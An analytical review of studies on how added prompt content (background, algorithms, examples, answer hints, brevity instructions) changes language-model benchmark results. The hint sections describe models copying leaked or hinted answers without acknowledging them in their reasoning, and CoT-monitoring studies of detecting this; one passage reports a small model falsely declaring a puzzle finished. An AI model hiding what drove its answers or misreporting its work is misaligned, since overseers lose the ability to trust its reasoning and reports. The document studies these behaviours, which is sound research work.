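GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest score with background, solving 98.3% of the steps and 59 of the 64 main problems that remain in the corrected test. Models have more room to improve without background. The SciCode figures that people usually quote can't be used to measure this difference because, as Epoch AI explains, they come from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which publishes a single step-level score for each model. In July 2026 the best of those scores, on the uncorrected problems, was 60%.

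### What the background supplied

Hu and colleagues also examined why the background helped by comparing the code that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote with and without it. They used 31 steps where the background turned failure into success for at least two of the three models. They found four recurring causes, only one of which is plainly a missing fact.

That one is about light scattering straight back from a layered material. The light arrives with momentum k and leaves with momentum k in the opposite direction, so it transfers 2k to the material, but the models used k.

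In another problem, the models had the pieces but didn't assemble them correctly. Lasers hold a row of tiny particles in place, and the particles also push on each other through the light they scatter. The frequency at which particle i vibrates is:

Ωᵢ = √((kᵢ + Σⱼ kᵢⱼ)/m)

Here kᵢ is the stiffness of the particle's own trap, kᵢⱼ is the stiffness of its link to particle j, and m is its mass. Without the background, Claude left out kᵢ, GPT-5.5 left out the shift due to the links, and Gemini doubled kᵢ, although all three could presumably have followed the derivation.

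The other two causes don't fit the simple inference well. One problem statement gave an unusual version of the equations for a fluid-flow method, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version without saying so. The background fixed this by repeating the equations at the step where the model had to code them, which raised the score even though the prompt had contained the necessary information from the start. In a molecular simulation, the models chose the right method but made bookkeeping errors, such as halving a step that had already been halved. Here the background served as a check on the code, so supplying the method corrected errors in execution.

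Hu and colleagues call all the causes knowledge gaps, partly because the weaker DeepSeek models lost more without the background. But weaker models also overlook more instructions and make more slips. A third setting, in which the prompt only repeated the problem statement before each step, would show how much of the gain comes from repetition.

Some backgrounds also supply much more than others. In the *SciCode Verified* dataset, one problem is to write a function that performs Lanczos iteration, a standard way to build a set of perpendicular vectors from a symmetric matrix. The problem already names the method, so the background adds little new information for a model that learned the method in training.

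### Knowledge added to engineering problems

A benchmark can separate knowledge from other difficulties more clearly by rewriting each problem in several ways, as *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does for engineering. One version adds the relevant engineering knowledge, another leaves only the mathematics, and a third changes the numbers and setting to detect models that have memorised the original.

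One of their simplest problems asks how much energy a drone uses in 30 minutes at 200 watts. The version with added knowledge might state that energy is power multiplied by time in seconds. The mathematical version might simply ask for 200 × 1,800, which is 360,000. If a model failed the original but passed with the formula, it probably lacked the formula. If it failed even with the formula but could do the multiplication, it probably had trouble applying the formula, for instance by leaving the time in minutes. A model that failed all three would have a problem with arithmetic. SciCode's two settings can't separate these last two problems, because both require the model to write the whole program.

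Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the problems become more open-ended, and that even small changes to the numbers and setting lower it. The effect of small changes is also a reason to be cautious about results from the version with added knowledge, because rewriting a problem can affect the score whatever the new text contains.

*A Comprehensive Benchmark and Hierarchical Reasoning Prompting for Large Language Models* (2025) introduces an unrelated benchmark, also called "EngiBench", and pairs it with a general procedure in which the model breaks the problem down, applies knowledge, analyses and checks. It reports that the procedure notably improves accuracy. The procedure contains none of the knowledge that a particular problem needs, so this result is about organising the work.

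### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the other n − 1 disks to the middle peg. The largest disk then moves once, and the other n − 1 move again to sit on top of it. The number of moves is therefore:

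T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1, so T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The method stays the same as the puzzle grows, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a model can keep following a procedure.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the complete list of moves and checked each list with a simulator. A reply was marked wrong if it contained a single illegal move. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, gave 25 replies at each puzzle size and could use up to 64,000 tokens per reply. Claude with thinking was almost always right with five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail badly at seven or eight. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine.

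Shojaee and colleagues then added the algorithm to the prompt, as a short program in plain language that follows the three stages above. They expected this to help a lot, since following a procedure should take much less work than finding one. But accuracy didn't improve, and the models began to fail at about the same number of disks as before. They conclude that reasoning models have trouble with both discovering logical steps and carrying them out. With 25 replies at each puzzle size, they would have noticed a large benefit but could have missed a modest one.

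Because the puzzle is famous, the models may already have known the algorithm, in which case supplying it told them nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues addressed this by repeating the test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping. Red checkers start on the left of a row and blue ones on the right, with one empty space between them, and the two colours must swap places. Checkers move only forwards, either sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. Supplying the algorithm for this puzzle didn't help either.

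This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algorithm they supplied for Checker Jumping is a brute-force search. A model that followed it would still have to try every possible move and back up whenever it reached a dead end.

A much better method is to follow a fixed order of colours. At most one checker of each colour can move into the space at any time, so the order of the colours determines every move. With two checkers on each side, the order is one red move, two blue, two red, two blue and one red. With four on each side, where the models were already failing, the colours alternate in runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 24 moves. Supplying that order would have properly tested whether the models could execute a method they were given.

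The Hanoi algorithm is also hard to follow by hand because it calls itself repeatedly, so the solver must remember which stages remain unfinished. An equivalent rule needs only the current position. Every odd-numbered move takes the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction around a circle, and every even-numbered move is the only legal one that doesn't involve that disk. A model might follow this rule for longer. Shojaee and colleagues also told the models only that they "can use" the algorithm, and they don't report how many did.

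### Output length, and a program in place of a list

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the failures came from the length of the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for n disks takes roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks would need about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen would need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain failures there. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models choose to stop early. In someone else's rerun, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

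That surely explains some failures on the largest puzzles, but it doesn't explain illegal moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after only 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. A model that had only cut its list short would have written correct moves until it stopped.

Lawsen also asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing all 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the accuracy precisely.

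This result fits the narrower claim about execution quite well, although Lawsen presents it as a rebuttal. If the models could write the algorithm themselves, supplying it gave them nothing they lacked, and their trouble must have been in carrying it out. The result does count against the broader claim that they couldn't reason about large puzzles, although a model could have recalled such a well-known program from its training data.

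A model's success rate can also collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It would complete 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of nine-disk puzzles. An algorithm in the prompt would change these figures only if it made each move more reliable. The real models were less regular. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

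*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one such failure in a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a seven-disk puzzle. The model played correctly for 22 moves and then tried to put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. In the shortest solution, disk 1 moves on every odd-numbered turn, so move 23 should have been easy to get right. The model kept making illegal moves and reported at move 63 that it had finished. The shortest solution takes 127 moves for seven disks and 63 for six.

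Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each prompt started from the position the previous one had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still did badly with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks. The pair rarely broke the rules but often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

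Long answers were therefore not the whole problem. But starting from the middle also makes the task harder in one way, because the model has to work out which stage of the algorithm it has reached. The endless back-and-forth seems to come more from losing track of the stage than from being unable to make a legal move.

A cleaner test of execution would supply all the knowledge and the plan that the model needs. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), the prompt contains a dictionary that gives each word a number. At every turn the model receives some words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The dictionary is the knowledge and the list of words is the plan, so a wrong total can only come from a mistake in looking up, adding or remembering.

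Carrying out a plan also seems to be a large part of the difficulty in longer practical tasks. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) studies models that first choose a type of plan and then act on it. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success rose from 48% to 92% when the software that ran each plan matched the plan's type. On a set of real software bugs, it rose from 36% to 44%. The models made these plans themselves, but the same support might help a model carry out a plan supplied in the prompt.

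### When more help lowered scores

Showing a model a complete solution to a similar task can hurt its performance. In *BuildArena*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models build machines and bridges in a construction game with realistic physics. For the easiest bridge task, they compared a plain prompt with one that also showed a strong bridge, able to hold a load of 1,000. Each model tried each prompt 64 times.

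| Model | Success, no example | Success, example | Average load, no example | Average load, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 25.0% | 181.2 | 160.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 65.6% | 324.9 | 294.0 |

GPT-5's drop is about 2.8 standard errors and GPT-4o's about 1.9, so the harm is probably real. Xia and colleagues suggest that the example made the models copy its design instead of working out their own.

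Copying can't be the full explanation, because an accurate copy of that bridge would have held 1,000. Failed bridges seem to count as zero in the averages. If they do, GPT-5's successful bridges held about 380 on average without the example and about 450 with it, while the average for GPT-4o's successful bridges rose from about 450 to 640. The example apparently led both models to attempt stronger bridges that they were less able to finish. This would be another case of a model being given a good method that it couldn't carry out, although only comparing the bridges themselves could confirm it.

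Feedback on the models' own attempts worked much better. On the same task, every attempt that failed at first succeeded within five rounds of reports from the simulator.

More detailed instructions lowered scores in quantum programming. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (Cruz-Benito and Faro, 2026) tested 16 models on 350 exercises that use Qiskit, a Python toolkit for quantum computing. With a default prompt, which described the model as an expert and asked for code only, the models passed 55.4% of the exercises on average. They passed 54.0% with a minimal prompt and 50.8% with a detailed one. The gap between the default and detailed prompts is about 260 of the 5,600 combinations of model and exercise, too many to attribute to chance.

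The detailed prompt contained little guidance on how to solve the exercises. It specified which parts of the toolkit to import and included the version, "Qiskit (version 1.0+)". Cruz-Benito and Faro think that these instructions conflicted with habits the models had learned in training, and that the version number may have led some of them to use outdated import commands. The same kind of conflict arose in the fluid-flow problem from SciCode, where the models replaced the stated equations with the textbook ones. Adding text to that problem brought the models back to the stated equations, but here it may have led them to use the wrong commands. A simple check would be to run the detailed prompt without the version number.

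Five worked examples raised the average on these exercises slightly, to 57.8%. The examples came from the introductory topics, so they showed the expected style of code but not how to solve the harder problems. The bridge example, by contrast, gave a complete design for the task itself, and a model could go wrong by trying to reproduce it.

Models may struggle to apply even a method they know to a new problem. With each model using its best prompt, the models passed 55.5% of the exercises on Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, but only 34.4% of the exercises that asked them to apply it to a logic problem. The second group's name, SolveSATWithGrover, identifies the method, but the model still has to translate the logic problem into a form the algorithm can search.

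## Hints that give away the answer

A model given a hint that contains the answer can get the question right by copying it. Researchers use such hints mainly to test whether a reasoning trace shows what influenced the answer. Anthropic compares the test to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then checking whether the student mentions the note in their working.

The experimenter asks each question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that names an answer. The hint has influenced the model if the model gives the named answer only with the hint. A judge then reads the traces of the influenced replies and decides whether the model acknowledged the hint. Suppose a model answers 1,372 when asked for 98 × 14, but 1,392 after reading that a colleague thinks it is 1,392. If its trace contains only a multiplication that gives 1,392, the model has not acknowledged the hint.

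Comparing one reply without the hint to one reply with it can mislead, because models sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again. On a question with four options, a model that switches at random to another option has a one-in-three chance of picking the wrong option that the hint gave. The problem is worse when the hint is correct, because a model that first answered wrongly may succeed on its second attempt without using the hint. Asking many times with each prompt avoids this, but most of these experiments asked only once with each.

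### Mathematics problems with the answer attached

*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) used problems without answer options, because options are already a partial hint. The test set had 100 problems each from AIME (a hard high-school competition), MATH-500 (competition problems of mixed difficulty) and GSM-Hard (school word problems with awkward numbers), plus 100 logic problems. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted them with no hint and with several kinds of answer hint, each in a right and a wrong version.

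In one kind of hint, an eminent professor states the answer. In another, the professor gives an expression with two or four operations that the model has to evaluate. If the answer is 1,372, the expression might be (700 − 14) × 2. The last kind looks like a leak. It is a line of "restricted data" containing the answer and a reminder for a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model.

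Marioriyad and colleagues report accuracy as a share of valid replies, meaning those in the required format, so accuracy can rise even when the number of correct answers does not. With the right answer leaked, Gemini's accuracy on AIME rises from 68% to 92%, but its valid replies fall from 73 to 53, so it gave 50 correct answers without the hint and 49 with it. The table instead counts valid correct answers out of all 300 mathematics problems. The percentages show how often valid replies acknowledged the hint, averaged over the three sets.

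| Hint | GPT-4o, correct | GPT-4o, acknowledged | Gemini, correct | Gemini, acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | – | 202 | – |
| Right, stated | 206 | 1% | 240 | 4% |
| Right, two operations | 175 | 16% | 227 | 86% |
| Right, four operations | 176 | 22% | 223 | 84% |
| Right, leaked | 234 | 1% | 219 | 3% |
| Wrong, stated | 163 | 1% | 133 | 46% |
| Wrong, two operations | 143 | 12% | 138 | 81% |
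| Wrong, four operations | 135 | 22% | 149 | 86% |
| Wrong, leaked | 154 | 1% | 154 | 17% |

The clearest case of a model copying a leaked answer without saying so is GPT-4o on AIME. It solved 17 problems without a hint and 68 with the leaked answer, but only three of its replies mentioned the leak. At least 48 of the extra correct answers therefore came with working that didn't mention it. The low rates of mentioning the hint on MATH-500 are much weaker evidence of copying, because Gemini solved 86 of those problems without help and so rarely needed the hint.

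Gemini and GPT-4o both acknowledged hints given as expressions more often than hints that stated the answer. Marioriyad and colleagues put the rate for correct expressions above 80%, but that holds only for Gemini. GPT-4o's rates ranged from 7% to 39%. Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that complex hints push a model to state its reliance on them. A simpler explanation is that a model can copy a number without showing that it did, but usually has to evaluate an expression to use it, and the evaluation appears in the working. GPT-4o may often not have evaluated the expressions, since correct ones gained it only about 15 correct answers, compared with 45 for correct stated answers.

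Wrong expressions hurt GPT-4o's performance more than wrong stated answers did, mainly on GSM-Hard. It solved 67 of those problems with no hint, 72 with a wrong stated answer, 52 with a wrong two-operation expression and 40 with a wrong four-operation expression. School word problems call for short calculations like these, so the model may have treated the expression as a method, in which case it was also a wrong hint about the method.

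Some of the wrong answers were implausible. Marioriyad and colleagues made them by multiplying the right answer by a random number between 0.1 and 10, then adding or subtracting up to 100. Many of the results would have been impossible on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The totals for Gemini also overstate how often wrong hints misled it. With a wrong answer stated in the prompt, its valid replies on AIME fell from 73 to 35, and the invalid ones may have hit the 3,000-token limit or broken the format.

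### Hints the model has to decode

Newer models seem to treat plain and encoded hints much as Gemini did, at least in what they reveal. In 2026, Dhoot tested 11 models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. For each model, Dhoot chose 60 questions that it could usually answer, then added a hint that pointed to a wrong option. A plain hint named the letter. An encoded one might number the alphabet from A = 0 and give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which stands for C.

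Plain hints raised the rate at which models silently chose the hinted option by 3 to 38 percentage points, with the largest increase in GPT-5.5. Encoded hints raised it by at most 5 points, because the models rarely followed them and decoded them openly when they did. GPT-4o's losses on GSM-Hard are compatible with these results because an expression that produces a number can look like a step in a word problem, unlike an expression that produces a letter in a chemistry problem.

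Dhoot also checked whether the models could decode such hints without writing anything, and many could. But they followed a hint without mentioning it in fewer than 30% of cases for every combination of model and code. So needing to decode the hint in writing is not the only reason the models mention it.

One of the codes, which required calculating (381 × 350) mod 4, was easier than it looked because the remainder after dividing by 4 depends only on a number's last two digits. Here 81 leaves 1 and 50 leaves 2, so the product leaves 2. Longer numbers were meant to raise the difficulty, but extra digits at the front don't change the remainder. This may be why the models' success without writing out their working hardly varied with the length of the numbers.

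### Twelve open models and six hints

*Lie to Me* covers more models and more kinds of hint. It tested 12 open reasoning models on 198 questions from GPQA and 300 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, using six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong option. Averaged over the six kinds, the share of replies that switched to the hinted option ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

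Models that scored higher on the plain questions were not necessarily less likely to follow hints. DeepSeek R1 got 86.9% of the plain questions right but switched to the hinted option in 41.2% of its hinted replies, while Seed-1.6-Flash got 71.8% right and switched in only 22.4%.

The wording of the hint mattered a great deal. The next table shows the share of replies that changed, calculated from the published counts. The last two columns show how often each of two judges found that the trace acknowledged the hint.

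| Source of the hinted answer | Moved | Acknowledged, first judge | Acknowledged, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |

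The sixth hint only reordered the options to put the wrong answer first, and it changed about 3% of replies. The hint about unauthorised access also included an instruction to use the information, so some of its effect may come from the model following that instruction.

The judges disagree too much for the acknowledgement rates to be taken at face value. The first judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the trace depended on the hint. The second looked for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. A trace that mentions the professor but gives other reasons for the professor's answer could pass the keyword test and fail the first judge's test, which would account for the gap between 54% and 97%. The influence rates don't have this problem because they require only a comparison of answers.

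Acknowledgements of the hint are also far more common in the hidden reasoning than in the answer shown to the user, so someone who reads only the answer will miss most of the influence. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of influenced replies had an acknowledgement in the reasoning trace, and about 28.6% had one in the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Training a model to reason at length seems to make it more likely to acknowledge the influence of a cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training.

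### Moving a hinted trace to the plain question

None of these experiments shows whether an unmentioned hint changes the reasoning or only the final answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this by separating the reasoning trace from the hint that produced it. They used hinted prompts from Chua and Evans, in which a professor favours a wrong option, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs.

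1. They asked each MMLU question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of replies choosing the hinted option by at least 10 percentage points.
2. For each question, they picked out by hand one trace that reached the hinted option without mentioning the hint.
3. They took the hint out of the prompt, placed the first sentence of that trace after the plain question, and had the model finish the reply 100 times.
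4. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on to the end of the trace, recording each time how often the model chose the hinted option.

When the model was given sentences from reasoning written under the hint, but not the hint itself, the share of answers matching the hinted option usually rose gradually with each added sentence. If the hint had affected only the final answer, the share should have changed little until a sentence gave the answer away. If the hint had worked by introducing one bad step, the share should have jumped at that step. The model did not promptly identify a flaw in the sentences and move away from the hinted option.

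Across all the replies, the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they stop to reconsider, also appeared 30% less often with the hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack, and that the trace is real but biased reasoning.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a hint changes the reasoning as well as the answer. It shows that, on these questions, the hint affected the answer partly through the written steps, but not how much, because the hint may also have affected the answer directly. Measuring that would take the reverse experiment, with the hint left in the prompt and followed by a reasoning trace generated without it.

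The choice of traces is also a problem. All 40 ended at the hinted option, and any trace that argues for an option will make that option more likely, whatever prompted it. Suppose the hint raised an option's share from 30% to 40%. Then about three-quarters of the hinted replies that chose it might have chosen it anyway. A fair control would be to transplant unhinted traces that reached the same wrong option and check whether its share rose similarly. Counting "Wait" avoids this problem because it compares all the hinted replies with all the unhinted ones, but it shows only that the model reconsidered less often in its written reasoning.

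The experiment also didn't label solution paths, so it can't show a switch from calculation to symmetry, for example. Its questions came from a general exam, and in arithmetic the pull might be much more sudden. Given 98 × 14 and a false hint of 1,392, a model might round 98 to 100, work out 100 × 14 = 1,400 and then subtract 8 to reach the hinted answer. An unhinted model continuing from the first two steps would probably subtract 28 and get the right answer, so only the false subtraction could lead it to the wrong answer.

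### Why mathematics resists hints

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models hinted questions in algebra, school science, common sense and the subjects of MMLU. The models kept their own answers most often in algebra, while hints changed their answers far more often on common-sense questions. Working towards a definite result may leave less room for persuasion, but the models may also just have been surer of their algebra.

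The study also used probes, small programs trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Even when the trace never mentioned the hint, a probe applied at the end of the trace could identify the hinted option over 86% of the time in Qwen and Gemma models. Another probe predicted, before the model began writing, whether the hint would change its answer. Given one reply that the hint would change and one that it wouldn't, this probe ranked them correctly 65–82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

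Neither result proves that the model's answer was fixed in advance. The first probe also detected the hinted option in replies that ignored the hint, so the information was present whether or not the model used it. The second may have been detecting uncertainty, since an uncertain model is more likely to follow a hint.

In the one case traced in detail, the hinted option was easy to read at the start of the trace, almost unreadable in the middle and easy to read again near the end. This could mean that the model returned to the hint just before answering, a direct influence that *Thought Branches* did not measure. The written steps could also have gradually influenced the answer.

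Mathematics also makes copying easier to catch. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained models with a billion parameters to exploit correct answers in the prompt, then had other models try to detect this. On school word problems, reading the trace helped because the working often didn't match the answer. For example, one problem asks how long it takes to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day. If a trace divides 1,200 by 30, which gives 40, and then answers 60 days, the 60 clearly came from somewhere else. The trace was less useful on common-sense questions, where many different arguments can support the same answer. The trained models were small and wrote only a line or two of equations, and a stronger model could make its working match the answer.

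### What a correct answer is worth

The answers a benchmark leaks are the right ones, which models are least likely to mention. Gemini acknowledged a stated answer in 4% of its mathematics replies when the answer was right and 46% when it was wrong. *Lie to Me* recounts a similar finding by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The reason may be innocent, since a model has more cause to comment on an answer that conflicts with its working. Even so, a reasoning trace that doesn't mention a leaked answer is no evidence that the benchmark is free of them.

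GPT-4o's AIME score with leaked answers overstates its ability. The score was four times as high as without the leak, but at least three-quarters of the correct answers it gave with the leak came from copying or luck.

Checking that the solution looks complete is only a partial safeguard. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems under two conditions. In one, the prompt gave the answer and asked the model to reach it; in the other, the prompt left the answer out. Among solutions with the right result, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the trace 47% of the time when the prompt gave it, compared with 27% when it didn't.

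They then trained one copy of the model on each set of solutions. The copy trained on the unaided solutions scored 95.1% on MATH-500, and the other scored 78.9%, although every solution in both sets had passed the same check. Cutting the unaided solutions to the length of the others made no difference, so the content of the solutions caused the gap. Most of the loss came from asking the model to reach the answer. Showing the answer with a neutral instruction lowered the score by only about one point. A hint mentioned in passing may harm the reasoning much less than an instruction to justify the hinted answer.

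A model can also settle on an answer early without any hint, and its reasoning tends to be worse when it does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut traces off at regular intervals and asked for an answer each time to see when the model had settled on one. On GPQA, a set of science questions, another model found at least one flaw in 91.5% of the traces that settled early and 81.9% of those that settled gradually. On common-sense questions, the gap remained among traces with correct answers, where 12.5% and 3.7% had flaws. These are correlations, and the gap on GPQA is modest. But an answer hint gives the model something to settle on before it starts, so a correct answer after a hint is weak evidence of reasoning unless the model can also solve the problem without the hint.

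## Instructions to answer briefly or without working

Some instructions change only how much a model writes and let it choose its own method. The best-known is "Let's think step by step", which prompts the model to write more. When Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added it to school word problems in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, the score of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. In later experiments, researchers asked for short replies or only the answer. Written working still helps with hard problems, but recent models can also solve many problems without it, so reply length is a poor guide to how much a model has calculated.

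### The step-by-step prompt of 2022

The table shows some of the results for text-davinci-002, in percent.

| Task | Immediate answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (harder word problems) | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| Tracking a coin through four turns | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| AddSub (easier word problems) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
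| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The gains came on tasks that need several steps in a row. Suppose a coin starts heads up, Ann flips it, Ben doesn't, Cara does and Dev does. A model that writes the result after each person gets tails, tails, heads, tails, and each step needs only the previous result and one new fact. If the model must answer at once, it has to combine all four turns within a fixed number of layers before it writes anything. AddSub problems don't need several steps, so writing out the steps brought no benefit.

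Examples also raised accuracy more when they included the working. Eight examples with only questions and answers raised the MultiArith score to 33.8%, while eight with the working included raised it to 93.0%.

Kojima and colleagues ended the baseline prompt in this experiment with words such as "The answer (arabic numerals) is", so the model had to give its answer next. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of answers with and without working than to a test of adding a request for working to a plain question.

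The wording at the end of the prompt also affected the scores. The baseline of 12.8% on the coin problem is far below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so many replies probably failed because of their format. When the prompt ended with just "The answer is", the baseline rose to 53.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the whole gain from the step-by-step prompt came from the answer format. The step-by-step prompt raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with the original ending, but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the simpler one. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K hardly changed between the two endings, so the answer format doesn't explain them.

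Later papers give a similar account of which tasks benefit from extra reasoning. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) lists arithmetic, geometry, algorithms, formal logic and strategic games among the tasks that generally benefit, and factual retrieval among those that often don't. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that long thinking helps notably only on challenging problems, and that skipping it can be better on simple ones.

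### Asking newer models to think

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with eight newer models. They asked each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond 25 times with each of three prompts. The direct prompt told the model to answer without any explanation or thinking. The second told it to "Think step by step." The default prompt gave neither instruction and, unlike the other two, did not specify an answer format.

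Five of the models were not reasoning models. Compared with the direct prompt, the step-by-step prompt raised their average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, was not statistically significant. Replies took about 5 to 15 seconds longer, an increase of 35% to 600%.

Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times and also counted the questions that a model got right every time. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's total rose by 20 and GPT-4o's didn't change significantly, but the other three models' totals fell. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell by 34. Gemini 2.0 Flash's also fell, even though it had the largest gain in average accuracy.

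A small error rate is enough to cause this. Suppose a model always gets an easy question right when it answers directly, but makes a slip in 3% of its written solutions. Its average on that question falls by only 3 points, but its chance of 25 correct answers in a row falls to 0.97²⁵, or 47%. A hard question that goes from 20% to 50% raises the average by 30 points but doesn't increase the number of perfect scores. Meincke and colleagues interpret their results as this kind of trade-off, with better performance on difficult questions but occasional errors on easy ones. Someone who needs one good attempt at a hard problem could reasonably choose a different prompt from someone who needs the same answer every time.

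The three reasoning models gained much less. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also answered 26 fewer questions correctly on every attempt. Replies took 20% to 80% longer, an increase of about 10 to 20 seconds.

This would be expected if their training led them to reason under both prompts, so that the step-by-step prompt mostly added a second round of explanation. For the older models, the direct prompt did remove most of the working. But many of them also wrote some working under the default prompt, so part of the apparent benefit of asking for reasoning is the harm done by forbidding it.

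### A brevity instruction and the ranking of models

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that limiting the length of working raised large models' scores on certain problems, the opposite of what would be expected if working helps. Hakim gave 31 models 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models (up to 10 billion parameters) beat large ones (70 billion or more) by an average of over 5 percentage points. Large models won by that margin on 715.

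Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three prompts. The standard prompt was the one from the first round. With the brief prompt, Hakim asked the models to solve mathematics problems "in under 50 words" and to answer most multiple-choice questions with a letter and one sentence of explanation. With the direct prompt, Hakim asked for the answer alone.

With the standard prompt, the small models scored 84.4% and the large ones 40.2%. With the brief prompt, the small models dropped about 3 points and the large ones rose to 66.5%. The large models' median reply shrank from 197 tokens to 78. The next table shows the small models' lead in percentage points, which is negative where the large models were ahead.

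| Benchmark | Problems chosen | Standard prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 of 300 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 of 300 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 of 285 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 of 300 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 13 of 300 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

Hakim concludes that large models write too much, that the extra text introduces errors, and that brief answers reveal their true ability. The paper's title overstates the change, because the ranking reversed on only two of the five benchmarks, which together supplied 24 problems. Hakim had picked those problems because the large models lost on them, so the reversal only gave the large models back their usual lead. The new leads are also small for so few problems. If we treat every answer as independent, the 7.7-point lead on GSM8K is about one standard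 error and the 15.9-point lead on MMLU-STEM is about 1.4.

### Choosing problems after seeing the results

The way Hakim chose the problems could produce much of this effect even if brevity did nothing. Suppose a large model gets 90% of 1,000 problems right and a small one gets 70%, and each misses a different random set of problems whenever the prompt is reworded. The small model will be right and the large one wrong on about 70 problems. If the experimenter selects those 70, the small model starts with a score of 100% and the large one with 0%. A new wording that has no effect on ability will still bring the small model to about 70% and the large one to about 90%, so it will seem to have raised the large model's score by 90 points and reversed the ranking.

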